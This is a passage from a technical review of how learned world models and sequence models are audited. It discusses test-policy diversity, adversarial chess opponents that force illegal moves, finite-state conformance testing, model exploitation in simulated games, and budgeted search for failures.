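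Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. They compared agents on 31 simulated tasks, with three random seeds. An online agent collected its own data as it learned. Two offline agents learned only from the online agent's data. One had all of it from the start, and the other received the same batches in the same order as the online agent.

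The offline agents often did worse than the online agent, despite having the same data. In a maze, only the online agent reached the goal. The median place on its final route had appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the two offline agents' routes. The offline agents' policies had moved into places with little data, and unlike the online agent, they could not collect more there.

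In another experiment, Chen and colleagues also kept the world model the same. They gave an offline agent an exact copy of the online agent's model at every training step, so only the policy was learned separately. The offline agent's performance still fell substantially on a task with a four-legged robot, but barely changed on one with a hopping robot. The same model can therefore support a good policy in one run and a poor one in another, and the policy that collected the data is probably too easy a test of the model.

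Offline agents trained on Plan2Explore data generally did better than the online agents that had collected it, and sometimes matched online agents trained for the task. On two hard tasks, however, data from pure exploration gave much worse results than task-directed data. Combining the task reward with the disagreement reward worked better than either reward alone on one of these, the four-legged robot's running task. Exploratory test policies could similarly waste most of their episodes on situations that no useful policy would encounter.

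Training on narrow data can also produce the kind of predictor that Nam and colleagues describe, which ignores actions. Bateman and colleagues trained a model of the Four Rooms maze on 150 episodes from an expert, then tested it on every action in every state. In most places the model predicted the expert's usual move, regardless of the action it was given. A model trained on 300,000 episodes from the same kind of expert responded almost perfectly to the actions. The expert's choices were nearly deterministic, so an audit that used only the expert would probably have passed both models.

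They also prove a limit on how much any model can gain from seeing the action. Let $p$ be the true transition rule and $\hat p$ the model's, with $\hat p(\cdot\mid s)$ the model's prediction averaged over the policy's actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot|s)\big)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big]\le I(A;S'\mid S).$$

The left side is the prediction error without the action minus the error with it. The right side is the mutual information between the action and the next state. Bateman and colleagues use the result to argue for better training data, but both sides depend on the states and actions used in the evaluation, so the result applies equally to test policies.

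At the fork in the road, the bound is 0.69 for a policy that turns left half the time, 0.20 for one that turns left 5% of the time, and 0 for one that always turns left. The always-left policy exposes the false reward, but on its own it can't show whether the model responds to the action. Alternating it with a policy that always turns right raises the bound to 0.69.

To collect more informative data, they reward a policy for each step from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

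$$r=\log q(a\mid s,s')-\log\beta(a\mid s)+\log\rho(s)-\log d(s).$$

Here $\beta$ gives the action probabilities in the existing data, and $q$ gives them once the outcome is known. The first two terms are large when the outcome reveals an unusual action. The other two are large in states that matter to the evaluation (high $\rho$) but are rare in the data (low $d$). Adding 500 of these episodes to the 3,000 expert episodes raised joint recall on the imitating policy's episodes from 0.203 to 0.344, compared with 0.224 for a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. The same reward might work well for training test policies, but nobody tried this in the experiments.

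In Four Rooms, a much simpler method, taking random actions from uniformly chosen starting states, produced the most useful training data. Random actions from one fixed starting state did far worse. An auditor who can restart a simulator in any state may therefore gain more from varying the starting states than from using elaborate policies.

In a larger study, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that missing data cause many failures. They trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks. They use "hallucination" to mean a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what happens. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, three signals computed from the model itself each had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with its prediction error. One of these signals is the variation among predictions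 that start from different random noise.

The correlations don't show that a lack of data causes the failures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the three signals scored 0.92 to 0.94 at identifying predictions that diverged from the true scene, but the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93. The number of training frames for a task scored only 0.53, although it is a crude measure of coverage.

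Hansen and Wang's sampling experiment is stronger evidence. The original training drew frames uniformly, so tasks with long episodes dominated. They trained the part of the model that predicts motion for another 30,000 steps, with equal weight for each task. They then swapped recorded actions at random and divided the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio near 1 means that the action barely affects the model's prediction. Equal weighting raised the ratio by 0.27, while the same number of extra steps with the original sampling raised it by only 0.02, even though the image encoder in that run had received equal weighting.

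### The same models under different test policies

Some of these studies also test the same models on episodes from more than one policy, which is closer to an auditor's problem. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned copies of their model with 50 episodes per task from different sources, then tested them on ten tasks absent from the original training. The first two columns of results show how much better the predictions were, in decibels, than repeating the last frame. The planning score ranges from 0 to 1.

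| Fine-tuning data | Expert test episodes | Human-play test episodes | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.74 | 3.59 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | 2.64 | 3.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.20 | 5.58 | 0.362 |
| Curiosity, using one of the three signals | 2.66 | 3.35 | 0.325 |

The model fine-tuned on random actions ranks last of the four on expert episodes and in planning, but second on human play, ahead of the model fine-tuned on expert data. Human play was the more varied test, because the players explored freely instead of pursuing the task, but it was more misleading about how these two models compare in planning. Planning on these tasks depends mostly on accurate predictions near successful behaviour. Similarity between training and test data also explains part of the pattern, and the planning scores come from only three episodes per task.

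The choice of test episodes can also decide whether a model passes a fixed threshold. Hansen and Wang count actions as ignored when the ratio from the action-swapping test is below 1.1. Before fine-tuning, their base model averaged below this threshold on the expert's episodes (1.08) and above it on human play (1.16).

The rankings that Bateman and colleagues report also change. They used three test policies for Push-T: one that imitates the expert, one that pushes the block away from the target, and one that switches between the two. The table gives joint recall.

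| Training data | Imitating | Switching | Pushing away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 expert episodes and 500 chosen with their reward | 0.344 | 0.411 | 0.165 |
| 3,000 recovery episodes | 0.266 | 0.466 | 0.226 |
| 300,000 expert episodes | 0.224 | 0.432 | 0.198 |

The first model is clearly the best on the imitating policy but the worst on the other two, although its deficit on the switching policy is within the margin of error. An auditor who used only the imitating policy would choose the first model, but one who averaged over all three policies would narrowly prefer the second.

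In the most direct study of test conditions, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained several world models on the same expert recordings of Push-T, then tested them on four sets of 256 episodes, each further from those recordings than the last. The sets were expert episodes from the training set, held-out expert episodes, episodes from a random policy, and random episodes with changes in colour, shape, size and other features. The study appears in *stable-worldmodel*, which presents a software platform for training and testing world models.

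In these tests, the policy only supplies recorded episodes. The auditor picks a starting state and a goal that are 25 steps apart in an episode, and a planner using the world model has 50 steps to get from one to the other. The table compares the planner's success rates on episodes from expert and random policies.

| World model | Expert episodes | Random episodes |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 94% | 50.8% |
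| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% |

DINO-WM falls from a close second to a distant last, and the 16-percentage-point gap between LeWM and PLDM disappears. The expert results come from only 50 episodes per model, but a drop from 92% to 20% is far too large to be sampling error.

Maes and colleagues examined two models, LeWM and PLDM, and found that prediction error rose from level to level in both. Within each level, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. They conclude that unfamiliar situations cause the failures more than the size of the prediction error does. The average error may also mix mistakes that ruin a plan with many that don't affect it. In either case, an auditor who uses varied policies but measures only average prediction error could still miss the failures.

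Some failures cannot be found with any policy. Changing the background colour reduced LeWM's success on random episodes from 50.8% to 6%. No actions in the original simulator would have changed the background, so the auditor has to vary the scene separately.

None of the four studies compares a diverse test policy set with a narrow one of the same size. Such a comparison would keep the model and the number of real episodes fixed, draw one set from a single policy and the other from policies trained to differ, and count the errors each set reveals. It would need a model whose errors are already known, because otherwise nobody could tell which errors each set missed.

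## Tests on games and maps whose rules are known exactly

A short program can list the legal moves in any chess position, so an auditor can recognise every illegal move a chess-playing model makes. The same program can confirm that a test game was legal up to the model's turn. If the model then makes an illegal move, the error must come from the model rather than from a noisy sensor or an impossible test. Street maps and simple logic puzzles have the same advantage.

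Many of these tests use sequence models, which are networks trained to predict the next item (or token) in a sequence. A sequence model trained on chess transcripts receives only lists of moves, without a board, so it has to track the position in some way to predict legal moves reliably. Researchers call what it has learned about the board and the rules its implicit world model. The test policy is the rule that chooses the other moves in the game.

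### Taxi routes with detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained sequence models on taxi journeys through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, the shortest-route model found the shortest route 97% of the time, and its most probable next turn was nearly always legal.

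They then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one, either a random one or the one the model rated least likely. A legal route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of journeys that stayed legal to the end.

| Training routes | Replacement | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
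| Shortest | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest | Least likely | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Random walks | Least likely | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 directions, so with a 1% detour rate, only about a third of journeys would include one. About 30% of journeys failed, so the model probably went wrong on nearly every journey with a detour. Using the least likely direction as the replacement clearly did more damage than using a random one only for the random-walk model at the highest detour rate. Models of the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. With 10% random detours, a model trained on championship games completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for a model trained on synthetic games.

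Checking only the next turn missed these failures because a model can pass that check without tracking the state of the game or map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random, without using the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two positions can allow the same next move and differ only in what they allow many moves later, so a test has to continue long enough to reach the difference.

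Vafa and colleagues took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether each model allowed the same continuations after both. The random-walk model did so for half of the sampled cases and the shortest-route model for 10%. When they looked only one step ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%. These scores depend on a threshold, because a network gives almost every continuation some probability. They counted a direction as allowed if its probability was above 0.01.

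### Chess games that force illegal moves

More recent work avoids the threshold and chooses every opposing move, not just occasional detours. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, define soundness as follows. Let $W(s)$ be the set of legal moves after a sequence of moves $s$, and let $m(s)$ be the move that the model makes. The model is sound if

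$$m(s)\in W(s)\qquad\text{for every legal }s\text{ with }W(s)\neq\varnothing.$$

In the main experiments, the model always makes its most probable move. Nobody can check every legal game, so Balogh and Jelasity search for a counterexample by playing against the model. A fixed rule plays White and the model plays Black. At each turn, White makes the legal move with the highest score under one of five rules:

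- Random: every legal move is equally likely.
- Favourite: the legal move that the model itself rates most likely.
- Least likely: the legal move that the model rates least likely, as in the adversarial taxi detours.
- Board-probe error: the move after which a probe, a small decoder trained to read the position from the model's internal code, makes the largest error.
- Illegal reply: the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

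The last rule tries out each candidate move and compares the model's possible replies with those the rules of chess allow. Because the legal replies are known in advance, White can measure the error a move would cause without playing it. None of the five rules learns from earlier games, unlike an adversary trained by reinforcement learning.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models, each with 86 million parameters, on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality human games, 8 million games that the chess engine Stockfish played against other engines, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

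They trained models on each set with four objectives. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all the legal options. The third and fourth were the first two with a board probe added and trained together with the model.

Each test started from one of 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. White succeeded if the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. The table shows results for next-token training on 10 million random games. In the sampled games, the model drew each token from its four most probable ones. The times are for those games, run on a single H100 graphics processor.

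| White's rule | Success, most probable reply | Success, sampled reply | Seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.9 |
| Favourite | 0.172 | 0.315 | 0.9 |
| Least likely | 0.516 | 0.944 | 1.5 |
| Board-probe error | 0.541 | 0.706 | 15.9 |
| Illegal reply | 0.972 | 0.958 | 28.7 |

In ordinary test games, 99.86% of this model's moves were legal. If its mistakes were independent, about 13% of 100-move games would contain an illegal move. The illegal-reply rule forced an illegal move in 97% of games. It was the strongest rule against all 24 models, none of which was sound.

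Steering the model towards unfamiliar positions was less effective than playing at random, at least when the model made its most probable move. The model can still get an unusual position right, so an auditor who can measure the error should aim directly for positions where it is large.

The least-likely rule is more effective than the first column of results suggests. Against sampled replies, it nearly matched the strongest rule while using about a twentieth of the compute. It may do well against sampled replies because, in strange positions, the model gives illegal moves some probability without ranking any of them first. The rule also did slightly better than random play (0.726 versus 0.703) when Balogh and Jelasity repeated the main experiment with a different network design.

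The ranking also depends on what counts as a failure. In about half of the illegal-reply rule's successes, the model wrongly predicted that the game had ended. If only illegal moves count, the rule's success rate falls to 0.445, the least-likely rule's to 0.256 and random play's to 0.093. The least-likely rule is then well ahead of random play.

For random play, the published breakdown into illegal moves and false endings accounts for only 0.257 of the 0.673 total. Game length may explain part of the rest. No training game was longer than 150 moves, counting both players, and many models became extremely unreliable beyond that length. Games against random play lasted 107 moves on average after the opening, compared with 52 against the illegal-reply rule, so more of them would have reached 150 moves.

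Game length also complicates the comparison of training objectives. After training on the same 10 million games, a model trained to spread its probability over all legal options lasted an average of 81 moves against the illegal-reply rule, while a model trained on next-token prediction lasted 52. But the rule's final success rate was higher against the first model, at 0.992 compared with 0.972. For games that end within 60 moves, the model with the higher overall failure rate could be the better choice.

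### Unfamiliar openings

In games that began with openings from the training data, next-token models trained on large sets of human or engine games seemed much more reliable. Against the Lichess model, random play succeeded in only 11% of these games and the illegal-reply rule in about 39%. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test with openings that were absent from the training set and made of random legal moves.

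| White's rule | Training opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Least likely | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Illegal reply | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

They suggest that the model had learned to make good moves as well as legal ones, and that these good moves kept returning the game to familiar positions. White's rule chooses only half of the moves, so even a strong rule may not prevent this. A longer opening also brings the game closer to the 150-move limit, which may account for some of the increase. But the success rate of the illegal-reply rule had already risen by 28 percentage points after 20 random moves, so starting positions matter here as they did in Four Rooms.

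### Reading the board from the code

The board probes test whether a model whose representation contains the right information also makes the right predictions. Balogh and Jelasity trained a probe together with the next-token model on 10 million random games, and the probe correctly identified the contents of nearly every square in ordinary games. Yet the illegal-reply rule still succeeded in 97.6% of games against that model, compared with 97.2% against the model trained without the probe.

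Choosing moves to confuse the probe was also a weak way to make the model play illegal moves. These moves increased the probe's errors, but in the main example they led to fewer failures than random moves did. When the model made an illegal move in these games, the move was legal on the board decoded by the probe only 14% of the time. In the other cases, the decoded board was enough to rule the move out.

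So an accurate decoder doesn't prove that the model uses what the decoder finds, which agrees with Zhou's grid-world results. Showing that a representation is sufficient doesn't prove it either, because sufficiency concerns what the representation makes possible, not what the rest of the network does with it. Empty squares can also inflate a decoder's score because they are easy to guess. A probe trained separately on the main model was right about 95.5% of all squares but only 88.1% of those that held a piece or that it predicted to hold one.

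Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change to the code that would most improve the probe with the change that would most improve next-token prediction. They found the two directions nearly perpendicular and take this as evidence that the tasks rely on independent parts of the code. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular. Earlier studies of Othello models argued that decoded boards do have a causal role. A more direct test would change the board information in the code and check whether the predicted move changes.

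### What one illegal move proves

A single illegal reply to a legal game proves that the model is unsound, but it doesn't show how often the model will fail in use. The model in the main example broke the rules in 26% of games when it chose the moves for both sides, far fewer than when its opponent followed the illegal-reply rule. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, the auditor needs opponents that play like the real ones.

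Soundness also requires only that a model's moves be legal, not that the model recognize every legal move. A model that gave one legal move in each position all the probability, and every other legal move none, would be sound, but a planner that relied on those probabilities would miss most of its options. Balogh and Jelasity concentrate on soundness because a 1967 result shows that example sequences alone are not enough to guarantee learning exactly the right set of legal sequences, even for quite simple rules.

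### When passing every test is a proof

For small enough systems, a finite set of tests can prove that a model is correct, even though a search that finds no illegal moves doesn't prove that a model is sound. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) shows how to build such a set for finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and, for each input, produce an output and move to a definite next state.

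Take a turnstile that a coin unlocks. A push then lets one person through and locks it again, while a push on the locked turnstile does nothing. Suppose a model of it has at most $k$ more states than the real turnstile. In the form that *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) gives, Chow's test suite is

$$T=P\cdot X^{\le k+1}\cdot W.$$

Every test joins three input sequences. The first reaches one of the real system's states and comes from $P$, which contains one such sequence for each state. The second is any sequence of up to $k+1$ inputs. The third comes from $W$, a set of sequences that can distinguish any two of those states by their outputs. For the turnstile, $P$ contains the empty sequence and "coin", and $W$ contains only "push".

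With no extra states, three runs are enough: push–push, coin–coin–push and coin–push–push. Each remaining test is the beginning of one of these runs. If a model with at most two states passes all three, it is correct for every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

The last part of each test is essential. Suppose the model wrongly leaves the turnstile unlocked after someone goes through. It still gives the right output for a coin and for a push in both states, and only the second push in coin–push–push reveals the mistake. Chow points out that trying every transition once finds wrong outputs but can miss wrong next states. An auditor who can't see the model's internal state therefore needs a policy cover that tries every action and then continues until a wrong next state would affect the output.

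Chow worked through three real designs by hand, assuming no extra states. One, a module of a process-control system with five states and four inputs, needed 48 tests averaging three inputs each. These tests found an error that a suite covering every pair of consecutive transitions could miss.

The suite remains manageable only while $k$ is small. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) notes that its size is polynomial if the tested system has no more states than the specification. For the turnstile, the number of runs is $3\times2^k$, which is 3,072 for 10 extra states and more than 3 million for 20. In general, *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) gives a worst-case length proportional to

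$$|X|^{k+1}\,n^3,$$

where $n$ is the number of states in the specification and $|X|$ is the number of inputs. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) describes the step that causes the exponential growth as unavoidable. Extra states can form a lock like the 20-step one described earlier, so a suite that leaves out its one correct sequence can miss the fault.

Without a limit on the number of states, no finite test suite can detect every faulty system. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) prove this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* by noting that if the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty system can behave correctly for the first $N$ inputs and go wrong on the next. They add that a tester usually has no sensible way to set a small limit on the number of extra states, since each additional yes-or-no variable in a program may double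 the number of states.

They also show that the guarantee covers more systems than Chow proved. His suite finds any fault as long as every state of the tested system is within $k$ inputs of a state that $P$ reaches. The number of such states can grow exponentially with $k$. The broader guarantee helps when faults occur close to normal behaviour.

Large networks are still far outside these limits. The specification for Vafa and colleagues' taxi map alone has about 21 million states, one for nearly every combination of current intersection and destination. With eight directions, the worst-case expression exceeds $10^{22}$ even with no extra states.

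The networks also seem to have many extra states. When a model allows different continuations after two routes to the same place, it is treating one real state as two. The random-walk model did this in half of the sampled cases, and nobody has a useful upper limit on how many such splits a network contains.

Peleska (2008), in *A Formal Introduction to Model-Based Testing*, calls a fault a "time bomb" if it appears only after a long period of correct behaviour. The chess models' sudden failures after 150 moves resemble time bombs, and a test suite with only shorter games would have missed them.

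## Experiments with learned adversaries and budgeted failure search

The opponents in the chess tests chose their moves by fixed rules. A policy can also learn from experience where a model makes errors, sometimes even though its designers only wanted it to play well.

### Policies that exploit a model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a video game in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. They trained a world model on 10,000 episodes of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside the model. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing in some episodes. It could also move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they started to form. Neither trick works in the real game.

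Researchers call this model exploitation. It is the reason that a policy optimised inside the audited model can serve as an adversarial policy.

A setting called temperature controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and compared their average scores in the model and in the game. The last column is the exploitability gap.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game | Gap |
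|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

A random policy survives for 210 steps in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. But at 0.10 the model's monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so random play would have exposed that error just as well as an optimised policy. The model is still inaccurate at 1.30, where the gap between survival times in the model and in the real game nearly disappears, because it doesn't represent the number of monsters correctly.

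The agent could also read the model's internal memory, which a player of the real game can't see. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this made the model easier to exploit. An auditor who wants a strong adversary should give it the same access.

The problem persists in current robotics. *WoVR* (2026) trains robot policies by reinforcement learning inside a video world model. Over long predicted episodes, errors accumulate until the model shows a success where the real attempt fails, and training then rewards the policy for the false success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting some predicted episodes close to the decisive moments, which leaves fewer steps for errors to build up. The model can also falsely predict success without an optimiser. In an example from *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a real robot arm failed when it executed an altered version of a successful action sequence,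 but the model still predicted success.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large. When the set contains all policies, including those that change their behaviour over time, a model reverses the order of at least one pair unless it ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value. The proof for ordinary policies uses small changes. If a small change to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in reality, the old and new versions are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two value functions rise and fall together, so they rank all policies the same way.

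An auditor learns little from the existence of a reversed pair alone, and the size of the real loss matters more. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a relaxed definition that allows a tolerance, and derives a horizon within which a model is guaranteed to meet that definition.

### Seeking reward and seeking error

A policy trained for high predicted return finds only some of a model's errors. Suppose a robot can open one of three doors.

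| Door | Predicted reward | Real reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Right | 1 | 10 | 9 |

A policy that seeks predicted reward opens the left door and reveals the overestimate. If engineers correct that error, the policy moves to the middle door and the exploitability gap falls to zero. But the robot misses the best door, the one on the right, because the model underestimates its reward. A policy that seeks prediction error would open that door first.

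The two searches also need different amounts of interaction with the real environment. A policy trained to maximize predicted reward can train inside the model and needs real trials only at the end, to measure the gap, while a policy trained to maximize error has to act in the real environment throughout its training.

Ha and Schmidhuber proposed collecting better training data with an error-seeking policy, which would act in the real game and receive the model's training loss as its reward. But this kind of reward can also keep the policy watching unpredictable noise, such as television static.

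*StressDream* (2026) keeps the policy fixed and adjusts the random noise from which a video model generates its predictions, in order to produce predictions with bad outcomes. Fine-tuning a robot policy on these pessimistic predictions gave higher success rates on every task than fine-tuning on ordinary ones. However, the search tests the policy more than the model. It can't reveal that the model is missing an outcome, because it only finds outcomes the model can generate.

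### An adversary in Minecraft

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to seek out errors in a 1.3-billion-parameter video world model of Minecraft. The model had first learned from recordings of people searching for caves. The adversary started as a copy of VPT, an existing policy for playing Minecraft. It plays the real game, and the model predicts the later frames from the opening frames and the adversary's actions.

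Two measures compare the predicted frames with the real frames from the game. The latent error is the root-mean-square difference between the codes that a fixed encoder produces for them. The motion error compares how each pixel moves from one frame to the next. In one clip, the player walks while turning the camera. During the turn, the model scored almost as well on three measures of appearance before adversarial training as after it, but its motion error reached more than 60 pixels per frame before training and 20 to 30 after.

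The score of an episode combines both errors:

$$\text{score}=Z(\ell_{\text{latent}})+\lambda\,Z(\ell_{\text{motion}})+\Delta\ell_{\text{latent}}.$$

Here $Z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for stored episodes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on motion. The last term is the change in the episode's latent error since the previous scoring, so an episode that the model has learned to predict loses priority.

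To keep the adversary from drifting into strange behaviour, Güzel and colleagues penalise it for acting differently from the original VPT policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{score}]-c\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big].$$

KL anchoring penalizes the adversary by $c$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from the reference policy. Suppose two actions are available in some state, and the reference policy takes one of them 1% of the time while the adversary takes it half the time. The divergence there is 1.61, so the penalty is 0.8 if $c=0.5$ and 2.4 if $c=1.5$. The adversary can still use unusual actions, but only where they add enough error to outweigh the penalty.

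A buffer keeps the 256 highest-scoring episodes. After every 24 episodes, the model trains on equal parts buffer episodes and human recordings, and the system then rescores the whole buffer. It is unclear how much the motion error guided the adversary itself. The main text gives the full score as the adversary's reward, but the published algorithm rewards latent error alone and uses the full score only to manage the buffer.

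Extra training can improve a model even without an adversary, so Güzel and colleagues ran a baseline with the same loop and amount of training, in which the unchanged VPT policy played all the episodes. The table shows latent errors.

| Test episodes | Original model | Baseline | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures from other runs' buffers | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 |
| New cave-search clips | 0.557 | 0.544 | 0.526 |
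| Human play on three other tasks | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Hardest tenth of those human clips | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |

The last column combines two versions of the adversary. The first two rows use a strong anchor ($c=1.5$), while the last two use a weaker one ($c=1.0$) and less weight on motion. Güzel and colleagues chose each version for the tests where they expected it to do well. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

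### Finding failures and training on them

Comparing the columns shows how well the adversary's episodes work as training data. In the first row, every model is tested on failures from buffers it did not train on, so memorisation can't explain the improvement. Error fell from 0.826 to 0.685, but about 70% of that fall also occurred in the baseline, and the adversary accounts for the other 30%. Its contribution was clearer in predictions lasting 10.8 seconds, where adversarial training lowered a measure of visual difference from 0.743 to 0.695, while the baseline ended at 0.745.

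The first column matters more to an auditor because the model is the same in every row. That model's error is much higher on the adversaries' stored episodes than on ordinary cave clips, and higher still on the hardest tenth of the human clips. Both groups consist of selected hard cases, so this isn't a fair comparison of adversaries with people. Still, an auditor who already has varied recordings may find large errors by sorting them, without training an adversary. A direct test would run the adversary and the reference policy for the same number of episodes against one unchanged model, then count the errors each exposed.

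The best evidence on whether the adversaries find new failures comes from the actions they took. Güzel and colleagues labelled each episode by its sustained actions, such as turning the camera quickly while sprinting and moving sideways. They found 27 combinations of actions in the adversaries' buffers that never appeared in the human recordings or the baseline's buffer. On these combinations, adversarial training reduced latent error by 4.5% and motion error by 9.1% relative to the baseline.

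The count probably overstates the adversary's advantage because it compares the pooled buffers of all the adversarial runs with a single baseline buffer, and more runs have more chances to produce a rare combination. A new combination also isn't necessarily a failure.

With the weakest anchor, $c=0.5$, the adversary began swinging the camera around, and late in training its camera moved about twice as fast as those of the other adversaries. The buffer's errors stayed high, but the episodes were poor training data, and this run contributed none of the 27 new combinations. An auditor might still want to know that the model fails during fast camera turns, if players make them, but a few examples would be enough, and the adversary kept producing more.

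### Searching starting positions on a budget

An auditor who can run only a few dozen tests can keep the policy fixed and search over the situations in which it starts. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BasinLens, a method that searches over conditions the environment normally accepts, such as starting positions, a goal or a short sequence of opening actions. The fixed policy takes over after any opening actions. The search never edits pixels or creates an impossible state.

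The main experiment uses the block-pushing task Push-T. Each input consists of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the block and the goal. Each coordinate can take five values, which gives 15,625 combinations. Removing those in which the agent or the goal is less than 80 pixels from the block leaves 12,016.

Each test runs one input with eight random seeds and averages the four largest prediction errors. This average is the input's score, minus a penalty if too little happens in the episodes. BasinLens first tests three random inputs, then repeats four steps:

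1. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score $\mu$ of each untested input and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate.
2. Take the 16 untested inputs with the highest $\mu+0.35\sigma$. They can be anywhere in the grid.
3. Take the four best inputs so far and list every valid input that differs from one of them in a single coordinate.
4. From both lists together, test the input with the highest value of

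$$A(x)=U(x)+0.10\,P(x)+0.08\,K(x)+0.05\,N(x).$$

$U$ is $\mu+0.35\sigma$, measured in standard deviations above the average score so far. $P$ is the score, on the same scale, of the best top input one change away from $x$. $K$ measures how close $x$ is to the four top inputs, and $N$ measures how far $x$ is from the nearest input already tested.

BasinLens sets $P$ to −3 for an input that is not one change away from any top input. Suppose one such input has $U=1.9$, and a second input has $U=1.5$ and a neighbour with a score of 2. Without the two smaller terms, their totals are 1.6 and 1.7, so BasinLens ranks the second input higher because it is near a known failure.

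Shi and colleagues ran each search 64 times and counted the runs that found at least one input with a score of 1.60 or more. The comparison methods were random search and a Gaussian-process search that uses only $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

| Inputs tested | Random | Gaussian process | BasinLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 6.2% |
| 32 | 4.7% | 23.4% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 40.6% | 54.7% |

Both guided methods were far better than random search at reaching this threshold. BasinLens outperformed the Gaussian process only at the largest budget, and that difference could be due to chance ($p=0.061$).

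The methods differ less in their average best score than in how often they crossed the threshold. After 64 tests, the average best score was 1.572 for BasinLens, 1.547 for the Gaussian process and 1.512 for random search, which is 4% below BasinLens. Random search succeeded about as often as we would expect if roughly 20 of the 12,016 inputs crossed the threshold. Guided search therefore helps most when an auditor needs to find one of the very worst cases.

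### Checking what a search has found

A search that keeps the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the error of the input it selects. Suppose 64 inputs all have a true error of 1.0, and the measurement noise is roughly normal with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The highest measurement will average nearly 1.5, although the selected input is no worse than the others. Retesting that input with fresh seeds would give about 1.0 on average.

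Shi and colleagues made this check in a smaller library of 576 inputs. They retested 24 of the inputs that BasinLens had selected, using 16 new seeds. The average error was 1.311, somewhat higher than the 1.186 for the environment's default starting position. But in a library this small, random search had found failures that were almost as severe. Its selected inputs averaged 1.292 on new seeds, and those selected by the Gaussian process averaged 1.278.

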